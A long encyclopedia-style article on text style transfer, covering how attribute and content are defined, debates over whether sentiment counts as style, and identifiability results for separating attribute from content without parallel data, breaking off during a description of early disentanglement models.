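# Text style transfer: changing one attribute of a text while keeping its content

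## What does text style transfer change, and what must it keep?

Text style transfer is a task in natural language processing in which a system rewrites a text to change one property, called the attribute, while keeping its content the same. The attribute may be formality, politeness, sentiment, toxicity or even the decade the text seems to come from. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer*, a survey of more than 100 papers, say the main uses include writing assistants, turning medical or legal prose into plain English, and toning down offensive posts. Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Text Style Transfer*, add privacy, since a whistleblower could use a program to disguise habits of phrasing that would identify them.

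Text style transfer systems of the 1980s relied on templates and hand-sorted phrases. Neural methods arrived in 2017, soon after Gatys and colleagues showed that a neural network could redraw a photograph in the style of a famous painting. The success with images raised hopes for text, but *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that changing a random word in a sentence will probably alter its meaning, whereas changing one pixel hardly alters what a viewer sees.

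### The task and its three demands

Let x be the source text and a the attribute's current value. The user names a target value, a′, and the system must produce a rewrite, x′. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the source is "Come and sit!", which is informal, the target value is formal, and the rewrite is "Please consider taking a seat." The system models p(x′ | a′, x), the probability of each possible rewrite given the target value and the source.

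A good rewrite has the attribute value a′, keeps the content of x, and reads as fluently as human writing. A system can easily meet two of these demands by neglecting the third. If it copies "Come and sit!" unchanged, it keeps the content and fluency but doesn't change the style. A system that answers every request for formality with "We thank you for your letter" is formal and fluent but loses the content. In their survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) report that systems which preserve meaning mostly do so by changing the style very little, and that bold changes of style tend to make the output hard to read.

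Style transfer differs from ordinary generation because it must keep the content of a source text. Researchers can also train a language model to produce text with a given attribute and no source. If such a model receives only the value "formal", "The committee will convene on Tuesday" is as good an answer as any other formal sentence. In style transfer, the same sentence would be wrong for a source about sitting down, because it doesn't keep that content.

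### Data and models

Parallel data are pairs of texts with the same content but different values of the attribute. Researchers built the best-known collection for formality by paying crowd workers to rewrite informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site, in a formal style. Jin and colleagues put it at 50,000 pairs. Another collection pairs lines from Shakespeare with modern translations, such as "he slew thy kinsman" with "he killed your relative". Researchers using such data don't have to define content in advance, because the people who wrote the pairs already decided what to keep in each sentence.

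Such pairs are scarce, so most research uses non-parallel data, which consists of separate collections of texts, each labeled with an attribute value, with no matched pairs between them. In the standard example, researchers use ratings to sort Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses into a negative collection and a positive one. No negative review is matched with a positive review of the same meal. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of data, so its system had to learn from the labels alone which parts of a sentence carry the attribute.

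Many neural systems for the task have two main parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source text into a representation, one or more vectors of numbers that stand for the text inside the model. The decoder uses that representation and the target value a′ to produce a new text word by word. An attribute classifier and a language model often help. The classifier learns from the labelled collections to predict which value a text has, and researchers use it to steer training or check the output. The language model assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it, and therefore to whole sentences, and very improbable sentences are often clumsy.

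Large language models can now do the task from an instruction and perhaps a few examples, without training for the particular attribute, as *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) notes. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2024 that further training on the task still improved results considerably. In the formal definition of the prompted task in *SynDec* (2025), a language model receives a text x in style s₁, a target style s₂ and a prompt p with the instruction, and returns a new text with a style of its own. The formula has no symbol for content, so what the model should keep depends on the wording of the prompt and on what the model has learned about what people usually preserve when they rephrase something.

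### Two ways to say what the attribute is

Linguists mostly use "style" to mean the manner in which something is said. Troiano and colleagues summarize the common view that content is what a person conveys and style is how they convey it. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, applies the same test, "How is it being said?" Its list of stylistic features includes vocabulary, formality, sentence length, the ordering of arguments, and statistical regularities that authors are often unaware of. On this view, one can decide whether a feature is stylistic before looking at any data, as a style guide does when it bans contractions such as "isn't" from formal prose. Even so, the line between style and content is not perfectly clear. *CoCoNUTS* counts a critical tone as style, but it is hard to see how one could remove the critical tone from a peer review and keep all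 of the criticism.

Most machine-learning work defines the attribute from data. It compares two labelled collections, such as positive and negative reviews, and treats whatever varies between them as the attribute and whatever stays constant as the content. Jin and colleagues, who adopt this data-driven definition for their survey, draw it and the linguistic definition of style as overlapping circles. Formality lies in the overlap, since linguists recognise it as a style and a large collection exists. A cheerful style fits only the linguistic definition, because nobody has assembled a large collection for it. The Yelp ratings fit only the data-driven one, because a collection exists but its halves differ in opinion. Jin and colleagues classify sentiment as a "content preference", together with topic and political slant, and keep "style features" for attributes like formality, politeness and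 toxicity.

The data-driven definition can count content as style, because collections differ in more than the labelled attribute. Hu and colleagues give the example of pizza. Most people love pizza, so the word "pizza" occurs more often in positive reviews than in negative ones. Taken literally, the definition makes the word part of the sentiment, but a system that turns a good review into a bad one should keep it. The labels can also be doubtful. Jin and colleagues report that for some collections that researchers had labelled automatically, by political slant or by gender-specific tone, human annotators disagreed or could not decide which label a text should have.

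This is why "attribute" is a safer word than "style" for what changes. Li and colleagues called their task "text attribute transfer", but "style transfer" is older and is still the usual name.

### Is the definition of content circular?

*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) turned the data-driven idea into a definition of content. Its system takes a sentence x and a new set of attribute values, and returns a sentence that has those values and keeps as much of the original content as possible. The paper defines content as "anything in x which does not depend on the attributes". This may seem circular, because content is defined as what stays when the attribute changes, and the attribute as what changes while the content stays.

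The formal definition avoids circularity by fixing the attributes first. Each training text comes with labels, such as a star rating or a product category, and content is everything the labels don't cover. Adding a label can therefore turn what was content into an attribute. Subramanian and colleagues labelled restaurant reviews by cuisine as well as sentiment. When they changed the cuisine from Asian to Mexican, the system turned "best thai food" into "best mexican food" and replaced the duck specials with guacamole. When they changed a product review's category from clothing to electronics, a complaint that the purchase had not helped with tennis elbow became a complaint that it had not helped with Windows XP. These replacements would be errors in an experiment on sentiment alone, because cuisine and product category would then be part of the content.

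The definition is therefore relative to a list of attributes, which is fine as long as everyone knows the list. A bigger problem is that "depend" can be read in two ways. On a statistical reading, a word depends on an attribute if its frequency differs between the labelled collections, so "pizza" depends on sentiment. On a stricter reading, part of a text depends on the attribute only if it has to change for the text to take the new value, so "pizza" does not. Subramanian and colleagues do not say which reading they mean, but a system trained on non-parallel data can learn only from the frequencies.

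Defining content by what the trained system preserves would be circular. Whatever the system changed along with the label would count as attribute, and no rewrite could fail to keep the content. The standard has to come from outside the system. Subramanian and colleagues used several such standards. They measured how many words and phrases a rewrite shared with its source, asked crowd workers to rate how well it kept the content, and collected reference edits from people whose task was to reach the new attribute value while keeping a large overlap with the original. For the ratings and reference edits, human readers decided what counted as content in each review.

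### Formality: the message can survive

"Come and sit!" and "Please consider taking a seat." make the same request at different levels of formality. Much formality data consists of similar pairs. Troiano and colleagues reprint one that matches the informal "I'd say it is punk though." with the formal "However, I do believe it to be punk." Both sentences express the same judgement and contrast it with whatever came before, though "I do believe" commits the speaker a little more firmly than "I'd say".

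Other examples preserve content less closely than their authors seem to notice. Hu and colleagues illustrate how formality varies "for similar content" with "let's hang out on Sunday afternoon!" and "We will arrange a meeting on Sunday afternoon." A friend who received the second sentence would expect a more formal occasion. Formality is tied to how familiar people are with each other and how serious the occasion is, so a rewrite that changes either can also change the message.

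A system can also change the message when the new style doesn't require it. Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, take the strict position that every rewrite should be a paraphrase of its source. Yet Troiano and colleagues quote an output from that paper, a rewrite from British into American English, in which "the BMA's own study of alternative therapy" became "the F.D.A.'s own study". The BMA is the British doctors' association and the FDA is the American drug regulator, so the rewrite credits the study to an organisation the source never mentioned. American English did not require this, since an American can write about the BMA. The swap is an off-target change, meaning a change to something other than the intended attribute, and it is easy to miss because the sentence reads so well.

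### Sentiment: the claim reverses

Sentiment, the positive or negative opinion that a text expresses, was the most popular attribute in the research that Jin and colleagues surveyed. The standard example, from Li and colleagues, changes "screen is just the right size" into "screen is too small". Both sentences are about the size of a screen, but they make conflicting claims. In another of their examples, a customer who praised the food and complained of "horrible staff" now recommends the "awesome staff". These rewrites preserve content if content means the topic, but not if it means what the author asserted, because the task itself requires reversing the author's opinion.

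Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018), in *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?*, object that sentiment is therefore not style at all. They compare "this place has great candy" with "this place has awful candy". Most people would say that the two sentences have the same style and different meanings. Suppose that a researcher nevertheless treats sentiment as style, and trains a system on a total of the form

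L_total(X) = A_semantic(X) + A_stylistic(X)

where X is the data and the two terms measure how accurately the system handles meaning and style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov see two possibilities. Either the style term is a function of the meaning term, and there is no separate style to transfer. Or the terms are independent, and one has to split the sentence so that "this place has candy" carries all of the meaning and "great" carries all of the style.

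They then describe some odd results of the split. "This place has average candy", "that fella sells awful caramels" and "those restaurants serve horrific bonbons" might all get similar total scores, because a better score on one term can offset a worse score on the other. "This place has cotton candy" would count as having the same meaning as "this place has great candy", but with neutral sentiment.

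This part of the argument proves less than they intend. Any total that adds two terms lets one compensate for the other, so a formality system would have the same problem. A better measure of meaning would also distinguish "cotton candy" from "great candy". Their stronger point is their criterion for style, that "any semantically relevant information could be expressed in any style". Formality nearly meets it, since an invitation, a complaint or a diagnosis can each be worded formally or informally. Sentiment does not, because no sincerely positive sentence about the staff conveys that the staff were rude. Changing "Hate when the bus is late" to the sarcastic "Love when the bus is late" keeps the complaint, but it is not an exception, because readers recover the complaint only by not taking "love" literally and the opinion itself has not changed.

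Tikhonov and Yamshchikov call such systems extremely useful for industrial tasks, and suggest that researchers simply speak of sentiment transfer. Krishna and colleagues are harsher, arguing that many systems that claim to do style transfer "inherently warp the input's meaning". Troiano and colleagues also agree with the objection, and describe an attempted compromise by Prabhumoye and colleagues, who wanted a rewrite to keep the author's intent, the purpose of the text, instead of its full content. For sentiment, this helps only if one describes the purpose very broadly, because someone who writes to criticise a restaurant and someone who writes to praise it share little beyond the purpose of reviewing it.

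The surveys give practical reasons for including sentiment. Jin and colleagues say that neural models need large collections, that few styles in the linguist's sense have them, and that ratings supply labels automatically. Hu and colleagues grant that sentiment transfer could be said to change the meaning, but include it because most of the methods run on any labelled collection, whatever the label stands for. Troiano and colleagues mention the large datasets, the industrial uses and the relative ease of recognising sentiment. These are sensible grounds for putting the methods into one survey, but they don't answer the objection that changing the sentiment changes the meaning. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) records that most papers kept treating sentiment as stylistic despite this objection. *Decomposing Textual Information For Style Transfer* (2019) makes a weaker claim, that the field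 broadly accepts sentiment as an attribute a system may change. The weaker claim is the defensible one, because a person can have good reason to flip the sentiment of a review, for instance to produce test data, without pretending that the review still makes the same point.

Li and colleagues aimed to flip the opinion in a text, whereas *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) treats the sentiment of a restaurant review as something that a change of style should leave alone. To check this, the paper rewrites each of ten reviews in the style of 100 other reviews and measures the sentiment of the results with a classifier. On average, positive reviews stayed positive and negative ones stayed negative, although the strength of the opinion shifted and some individual rewrites went wrong.

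### Author gender: the attribute belongs to the writer

The broad sense of style also includes attributes of a person rather than a text. Subramanian and colleagues trained their system on social-media posts labeled by the author's gender. The system changed a man's post, "Gotta say that beard makes you look like a Viking", to "Gotta say that hair makes you look like a Mermaid" for a female author.

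The result keeps the frame of the sentence and is fluent and even funny. But the beard belongs to the person the author is addressing. A woman can tell a man that he looks like a Viking, so the target value did not require changing the beard. The system probably changed it because women's posts in the collection mention beards and Vikings less often than men's do. The beard therefore counts as attribute on the statistical reading of "depend", but on the strict reading it is content that the system should have kept.

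Their restaurant reviews raise the same doubt. Changing the author's gender label from male to female turned "my wife and i" into "my husband and i", which follows from the label only if we assume the author is married to someone of the other sex. Dinner also became lunch, and a recommendation of a restaurant called India Garden became one for the veggie burrito. Neither of these last two changes has any evident connection with gender.

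Subramanian and colleagues labelled the Yelp reviews by gender indirectly, looking up each reviewer's name in a list of gendered names and discarding the reviews they could not label this way. The system therefore learned to imitate the writing of people whose names the list marks as female. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the traces of gender in such data range from harmless ones, such as first names, to stereotypes that they do not condone. More generally, Troiano and colleagues say that "gender correlates with, but is not, style".

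The correlation is also weak. When Subramanian and colleagues rewrote Yelp reviews to change only the apparent gender of the author, a classifier found the target gender in 59 per cent of the rewrites, against 50 per cent for unchanged copies of the source. For sentiment, the figure was 87 per cent. Part of the gap may be due to the system, and part may be because restaurant reviews reveal little about their authors' gender. This is hard to check with human judges. Troiano and colleagues report that Sudhakar and colleagues, who built another system for the same attribute in 2019, asked raters about fluency and meaning but not gender, because they thought it too hard to judge.

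## Can attribute and content be told apart without matched pairs of texts?

Non-parallel data do not show which formal text has the same content as a given informal one. Whether a system could work this out, even with unlimited data, depends on identifiability, which means that the observed data and some stated assumptions are enough to recover the hidden factors behind the data. Labelled collections alone are not enough to separate attribute from content. Researchers have proposed several assumptions to make this possible, but most fit text poorly.

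### A model of how the texts arise

Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, described non-parallel data with a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how each text is produced. The model draws an attribute value y from a distribution p(y) and, independently, content z from p(z). It then draws the text x from p(x | y, z). For formality, y would be "informal" or "formal", z the message, and x a sentence that expresses it.

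Because p(z) does not involve y, both collections have the same distribution of content. If 5 per cent of the informal texts ask someone to sit down, so do 5 per cent of the formal ones.

The data show how common each text is within its own collection. These are the marginal distributions, p(x₁ | y₁) for the informal texts and p(x₂ | y₂) for the formal ones. To rewrite a text, a system needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability that an informal text x₁ and a formal text x₂ express the same content:

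p(x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂) = ∫ p(z) p(x₁ | y₁, z) p(x₂ | y₂, z) dz

The integral runs over every possible content z and adds up the probability that both texts express it.

The marginals may not be enough to tell attribute and content apart. Suppose people make only two requests, to sit down and to leave, and each request has one informal and one formal wording. If the requests are equally common, each wording makes up half of its collection, informal or formal. A human reader can match the wordings by meaning, but a system that has only the frequencies cannot, because both ways of matching them fit the data. If 70 per cent of each collection were requests to sit down, the system could match the wordings by frequency.

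Shen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that the joint distribution can be recovered from the marginals only if any two different attribute values, y and y′, give different text distributions, p(x | y) and p(x | y′). Otherwise both collections could come from y, or one from y and the other from y′. The marginals would be the same in both cases, but the correct rewrites would differ.

An "attribute value" here includes how each content is worded. In the example with two equally common requests, a version of "formal" that swaps the two formal wordings therefore counts as another value of y. It produces the same collection, so the condition fails. The condition would also be sufficient for someone who already knew p(z) and p(x | y, z), because they could identify the attribute value from each collection. A system that must learn those distributions from the same data starts without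 that knowledge.

### The rotation example

Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with points instead of sentences. In two dimensions, let the content z be a point in the plane with the distribution N(0, I). This is a normal distribution with mean zero whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1, so the points form a round cloud around the origin. An attribute value is a pair (A, b), where the matrix A rotates or stretches the plane and b shifts it:

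x = Az + b + ε

The last term is random noise. We can ignore it and the shift here. Let the informal collection have A = I, so each content appears unchanged. Let the formal collection have A = R, a rotation by 90 degrees that takes (z₁, z₂) to (−z₂, z₁). The content (2, 1) then appears as (2, 1) in the informal collection and as (−1, 2) in the formal one, so a correct system would rewrite (2, 1) as (−1, 2).

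The covariance matrix of the formal collection, which describes the shape of its cloud, is R I Rᵀ = I. The formal collection therefore also has the distribution N(0, I), just as a round cloud looks the same after a quarter turn. The same data could have come from no rotation, which would make (2, 1) the right rewrite of itself, or from a half turn, which would make the right rewrite (−2, −1). More data would not show which rotation was used, because the distributions are identical in all three cases.

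A wrong pairing would also be hard to notice. If a system wrongly assumes no rotation, almost every rewrite has the wrong content, but the rewrites still have exactly the distribution of real formal texts. The system's content representation also carries no information about the attribute, so it meets the usual definition of disentanglement.

### Does a more complex content distribution help?

Shen and colleagues claimed that the ambiguity disappears if the content follows a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted combination of normal distributions N(μₖ, Σₖ). According to their Lemma 1, if two of the covariance matrices Σₖ differ, then different invertible affine transformations (multiplying by a matrix and adding a shift) always produce different data. From this they concluded in Theorem 1 that the right rewrites can be recovered when the mixture has "more than two different components".

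The claim is false as stated. Suppose half of the contents come from N(0, I) and half from N(0, 4I), two round clouds with the same centre, one twice as wide as the other. Their covariance matrices differ, as the lemma requires. But any rotation R satisfies R I Rᵀ = I and R(4I)Rᵀ = 4I, so it leaves the mixture unchanged, and (2, 1) could again belong with (−1, 2) or any other point at the same distance from the centre. Adding a third cloud, N(0, 9I), would satisfy the theorem's wording, but every rotation would still leave the mixture unchanged.

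The error is in the last step of the proof. Shen and colleagues compare two transformations, A and A′, that produce the same data, and set M = A⁻¹A′. They show that MΣₖMᵀ = Σₖ must hold for every component, and then state that M = I is the only solution if two of the covariance matrices differ. But if those two matrices are I and 4I, any rotation or reflection M satisfies the equation for both. M = −I solves it for every covariance matrix, because the two minus signs cancel, so no condition on the covariance matrices alone can guarantee that M = I.

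The claim also requires the content distribution to have no affine symmetry, meaning that no invertible affine transformation except the identity leaves it unchanged. In the plane, a mixture of three components meets this condition if their weights are different and their means do not lie on one line. A transformation that preserves the mixture has to take each component to one of equal weight, and so to itself. It therefore keeps the three means in place, and an affine transformation that fixes three such points fixes the whole plane. Moving one of the two clouds is not enough. If the wider cloud has its centre at (3, 0), rotations no longer fit, but a reflection in the horizontal axis still does, and it pairs (2, 1) with (2, −1).

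The intuition behind the claim survives. Irregular content is easier to match, just as requests with unequal frequencies are.

A second example from Shen and colleagues is closer to language. The content is a sequence of words in which each word's probability depends on the previous word, and the attribute is a code that replaces every word with another. Finding the code means finding a permutation P of the vocabulary that minimises ‖PᵀM₁P − M₂‖², where M₁ and M₂ are the tables of word-pair probabilities in the two collections. In general, this is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. It becomes much easier if every word has a distinctive set of neighbours.

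The researchers tested this on 200,000 sentences from reviews and another 200,000 in which they had replaced every word. They scored the decoded sentences with Bleu, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 100. Matching words by frequency scored 1.2, their own cross-aligned system 57.4, and a system trained on parallel data 97.2. So a system can recover a good deal of the text without pairs when both collections have the same content distribution, as they did here because all the sentences came from the same source.

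### The impossibility theorem

The missing condition concerns only affine transformations, but neural networks can learn much more flexible ones. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the ambiguity returns when flexible transformations are allowed. Their proof is for unlabelled data, such as images produced by hidden factors like an object's position and colour.

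The theorem applies when there are at least two such factors, they are statistically independent, and they have a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations then leave the distribution of the factors unchanged, although each new factor depends on every old one. Even if a method finds the true factors, another model with the transformed factors would generate exactly the same data, and the method's representation would be completely entangled relative to that model. The method uses only the data, so it cannot determine which model is true.

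The proof turns any set of independent factors into the round Gaussian cloud and rotates it there:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives independent uniform values between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution, which gives N(0, I).
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The distribution stays the same, but every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
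4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

For two uniform factors and a rotation of 45 degrees, the point (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is and (0.84, 0.50) moves to about (0.76, 0.76), so a change in one old factor becomes a change in both new ones. An ordinary 45-degree turn would change a uniform distribution on a square, but these curved transformations leave it the same. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors and expect a similar result for dependent ones.

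They concluded that the task may still be possible in practice, but that success depends on inductive biases (assumptions built into the model and suited to the data), which researchers should state. They also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and much of the rest came from settings and random starting points. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same conclusions.

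### What labels and matched samples add

The theorem only partly applies to style transfer, because the texts are labeled by attribute. A rival explanation must reproduce the informal and formal collections separately, which rules out many of the transformations used in the proof.

Suppose a text has one content coordinate, distributed as N(0, 1) in both collections, and one attribute coordinate, which averages −2 in informal texts and +2 in formal ones. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees would mix the two, and the new "content" coordinate would average about 1.4 in one collection and −1.4 in the other. The labels, together with the assumption that content has the same distribution in both collections, rule this mixture out.

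Labels do not rule out a transformation that rearranges the content of only one collection. In the rotation example, each point is labeled with its collection, but this does not help. A system can therefore learn from labels what marks a text as formal without learning which formal text corresponds to which informal one.

With matched pairs, we know which samples belong together. In the rotation example without noise, two pairs are enough to determine the matrix. If (1, 0) is matched with (0, 1), and (0, 1) with (−1, 0), the matrix must be R. More generally, a researcher can require the encoder to give both members of every pair the same content representation. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) reviews several proofs that this recovers the content under reasonable conditions. Also recovering the attribute requires a further assumption, usually that it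 is independent of the content.

Vega and Greiner (2022), in *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations*, found the same pattern when adapting a classifier to a new collection of data. Unlabelled data could not determine an arbitrary affine transformation between the collections. Some labelled examples eased the problem, but the matched pairs that could play this role for text are scarce.

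### Statistical independence

Other results don't require pairs. They treat the attribute as one or more variables y, such as the degree of formality, whose distribution differs between collections. The data follow x = g(y, z), where z is the content and g is a smooth, invertible function. Identifying the content means learning a representation ẑ = γ(z), where γ is one-to-one, so that ẑ contains everything about the content and nothing about the attribute.

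One approach assumes that attribute and content are statistically independent. The proof in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) requires at least 2n + 1 collections with sufficiently different attribute distributions for n attribute variables. A single variable therefore requires at least three collections, but ordinary style transfer has two. Shrestha and Fu point out that this line of work also assumes that all the hidden variables are independent of one another.

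Shrestha and Fu reduced the number of collections to two and required only that the content as a whole be independent of the attribute as a whole. They look for a representation whose content part has the same distribution in both collections and is independent of its attribute part. Their second theorem covers the case where the right number of variables for each part is unknown. If the attribute part has more dimensions than it needs, it can encode the entire text while the content part stays constant, which meets both requirements. To prevent this, they choose the solution whose attribute part uses the fewest dimensions.

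Both theorems also need a condition called domain variability. Any set of content-attribute combinations that has positive probability in every collection, and that cannot be defined by content alone, must differ in probability between at least two collections. Shrestha and Fu explain this as requiring sufficiently diverse attribute distributions, but as written it is much stricter. Suppose there are two collections with no attribute value in common, one informal and the other formal, and the contents are divided into two halves of equal probability. The set that combines informal values with one half and formal values with the other then has probability one half in each collection, which violates the condition. Any continuous content distribution allows such a division, so two collections of this kind can never meet the condition as written. The rotated Gaussian violates it in the same way.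 The theorems therefore exclude the pairing problem by assumption instead of solving it.

### Sparse influence

The assumption that attribute and content are independent is also doubtful for language. Yan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Generation with Identifiability Guarantees*, observe that positive food reviews use words like "tasty", while positive film reviews use words like "thrilling". The words that express the attribute depend on the content, and this dependence varies between collections of texts. Their model lets the content influence the attribute.

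They replace the independence assumption with the assumption that the attribute influences less of the text than the content does. For example, the tense of a sentence shows mostly in its verbs. The Jacobian of g, a table of partial derivatives, shows how much each number in x responds to a small change in each hidden variable. If every attribute variable affects fewer numbers in x than every content variable does, and some technical conditions hold, a model that reproduces the data with the fewest attribute influences identifies the content. Identifying the attribute also requires that the influences of an attribute variable and a content variable never overlap completely.

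Yan and colleagues tested the idea by changing the sentiment of reviews. When a simpler system tried to reverse "This guy is an awful actor", it produced "The guy is very flavorful", while theirs produced "This guy is an amazing actor!" They also compared versions of their system on Yelp reviews, using a classifier to check the sentiment and Bleu to measure overlap with the source:

| Version | Rewrites with the target sentiment | Overlap with the source |
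|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 61.9% | 25.7 |
| Allows dependence | 22.1% | 49.0 |
| Allows dependence, with the sparsity terms and a content mask | 34.3% | 50.1 |

The version that assumes independence lost much more of the source, but it also changed the sentiment far more often, and a system that changes less will overlap more with the source. The comparison between the other two versions is better evidence because the full system did better on both measures, though about two thirds of its rewrites still failed to reach the target sentiment.

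The assumption of sparse influence suits sentiment better than formality, even though formality is more clearly a style. Sentiment often depends on a word or two, as in "awful actor", whereas formality can affect every word, as when "Come and sit!" becomes "Please consider taking a seat."

### Orthogonal directions

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) drops the assumptions of both independence and sparsity. It instead assumes that a small change in content and a small change in attribute always move the data at right angles to each other. Attribute and content may still be correlated. For example, dark backgrounds could be more common behind some objects than others, as long as changing the background and changing the object have effects at right angles.

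The theorem has separate conditions for content and attribute. The proof for content follows Shrestha and Fu's earlier argument. It relies on matching the distribution of the data in each collection and on domain variability, so it has the same difficulty with that condition. It does not use orthogonality, which would not remove the rotation problem anyway, because rotating the content of one collection by 90 degrees leaves the space of content directions unchanged.

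The proof for the attribute relies on orthogonality. The researchers also assume that the attribute's Jacobian has full rank, so that every change in the attribute variables changes the data, and they require the learned model to satisfy the same orthogonality condition. Since the learned content ẑ does not respond to y, as already shown, any movement of the data caused by y must come from a change in the learned attribute ŷ. Therefore ŷ and y move the data in the same directions. Changing z moves the data at right angles to these directions, so none of that movement can come from ŷ, and ŷ depends on y alone.

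Real data are unlikely to meet the condition exactly. If the angle between the two sets of directions can fall short of 90 degrees by as much as ξ, the guarantee for content is unaffected, because its proof never used the angle. The learned attribute, however, may now respond to the content, within the limit

‖∂ŷ/∂z‖ ≤ sin ξ · ‖∂x/∂z‖ / σ_min

where ‖∂x/∂z‖ is the strength of the content's effect on the data, and σ_min is the smallest effect that a unit change in ŷ can have. For a shortfall of 10 degrees, sin ξ is about 0.17. If the other two quantities equal 1, the leak is at most 0.17, but if σ_min is only 0.1, the limit rises to 1.7. In a rewrite that borrows its attribute representation from another example, such a leak could carry over some of that example's content.

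Timilsina and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, animals and human faces, but not on text. In the animal pictures, the content was the pose and the attribute was the breed or species. Without the orthogonality term, changing the pose could also turn a tiger into a leopard. Adding the term kept the animal the same.

### Do the assumptions fit text?

Sparse influence and orthogonality concern infinitely small changes, which are impossible with words because no word is a tiny step away from "seat". Yan and colleagues applied the conditions to embeddings, the vectors of numbers that stand for words inside a model. But whether the conditions hold then depends on which vectors the model uses. Rotating all the vectors can spread an influence from one number to many, and stretching them along one axis can make a right angle oblique, although the language has not changed.

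The theorems also require each text to determine its content and attribute. "Love when the bus is late" can be sincere or sarcastic, so the text alone doesn't determine which of two opposite opinions it expresses.

One advantage of text being discrete is that its words cannot be smoothly rotated, so the ambiguity comes from possible swaps, as with the two equally common requests. Distinctive frequencies and neighbours can resolve some of these swaps, as in the code-breaking experiment.

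The assumption that content has the same distribution in both collections is the more serious problem. Positive and negative reviews differ in what they discuss as well as in their opinions, as the example of "pizza" showed. Shen and colleagues nevertheless made this assumption for Yelp reviews. They also gave every sentence its review's label, which they call "clearly an oversimplification", since some sentences are neutral.

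Training a system to satisfy the assumption can do damage when the assumption is false. Suppose that 70 of every 100 negative sentences are about service and 30 about food, and that the proportions are reversed among positive sentences. Shen and colleagues train their system so that the rewritten negative sentences, taken together, have the same distribution as real positive ones. A perfect match would require changing the topic of at least 40 of every 100 negative sentences. Better training would not remove these unwanted changes, because they result from meeting the training objective.

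Collections that differ in style in the ordinary sense can be even harder to use. *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of rewriting a modern article in an old literary style. The two collections may have very different vocabularies, which makes it hard for a classifier to separate style words from content words. A name such as "Oliver" should stay in the rewrite even if it is much more common in one collection than in the other. The paper calls sentiment transfer on Yelp "very idealized" by comparison, because a simple classifier can separate the two kinds of words.

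Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much a difference in content can mislead a classifier. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles, and varied how many passages the translations had in common. Their measure of overlap is

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

where C is the passage and S the translation. H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C; S) is the part of that uncertainty that knowing the passage removes. At α = 0 each translation supplies different passages, so the passage alone gives away the label. At α = 1 all translations supply the same passages, and the passage gives no clue.

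With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9 per cent accurate on test data with α = 0 but only 55.3 per cent accurate on test data with α = 1, where guessing would give 50. A classifier trained at α = 1 scored between about 86 and 89 per cent at every level of overlap. The researchers then tested whether a probe could use the classifiers' representations to match a passage in one translation with the same passage in another. The probe succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10 per cent for those trained at α = 1, so the high score at α = 0 had come largely from recognising content.

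The classifier trained at α = 1 was not told which passages matched, but equal content in both collections was enough for it to learn the attribute. The generative model of Shen and colleagues would suggest this result, though a classifier does not have to solve the harder problem of pairing the texts. Ordinary reviews are harder to place on this scale because the measure treats two passages as either identical or different. Two collections with no review in common would score α = 0 even if they discussed the same topics in the same proportions.

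## Did removing the attribute from the representation work?

From 2017 to 2019, most systems for non-parallel data tried to disentangle content from the attribute. The encoder was supposed to produce a representation z that held the content and nothing about the attribute, and the decoder received the attribute separately as a label.

Without matched pairs, these systems train the decoder to reproduce each text from its own representation, z, and its own label, so the z of a negative review always comes with the label "negative". If z already contains the sentiment, the decoder can reproduce the review without using the label. Changing the label to "positive" may then return the same negative review. Removing the sentiment from z would force the decoder to use the label.

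Several of these systems changed the attribute of many sentences, but researchers who examined the representations found that most of the attribute information was still there.

### Three designs

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, used a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over z instead of a single vector. A code c holds the attributes to be controlled, such as sentiment or tense, and z holds everything else. The basic loss is

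L_VAE = KL(q_E(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − E[log p_G(x | z, c)]

The first term measures how far the encoder's distribution q_E is from a standard normal distribution p(z), so storing information in z increases this term. The second term is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the decoder p_G gives the original sentence x a high probability.

Two further terms train the decoder on sentences it generates itself. The loss rises if an attribute classifier doesn't find the requested value c in a sentence, or if the encoder can't recover the z from which the sentence was generated. The encoder check is meant to stop a change of sentiment from altering anything else. The classifier and the decoder cooperate, and nothing in the design tests whether the z of a real review contains sentiment. The loss discourages this only indirectly, because repeating in z what c already supplies increases its first term.

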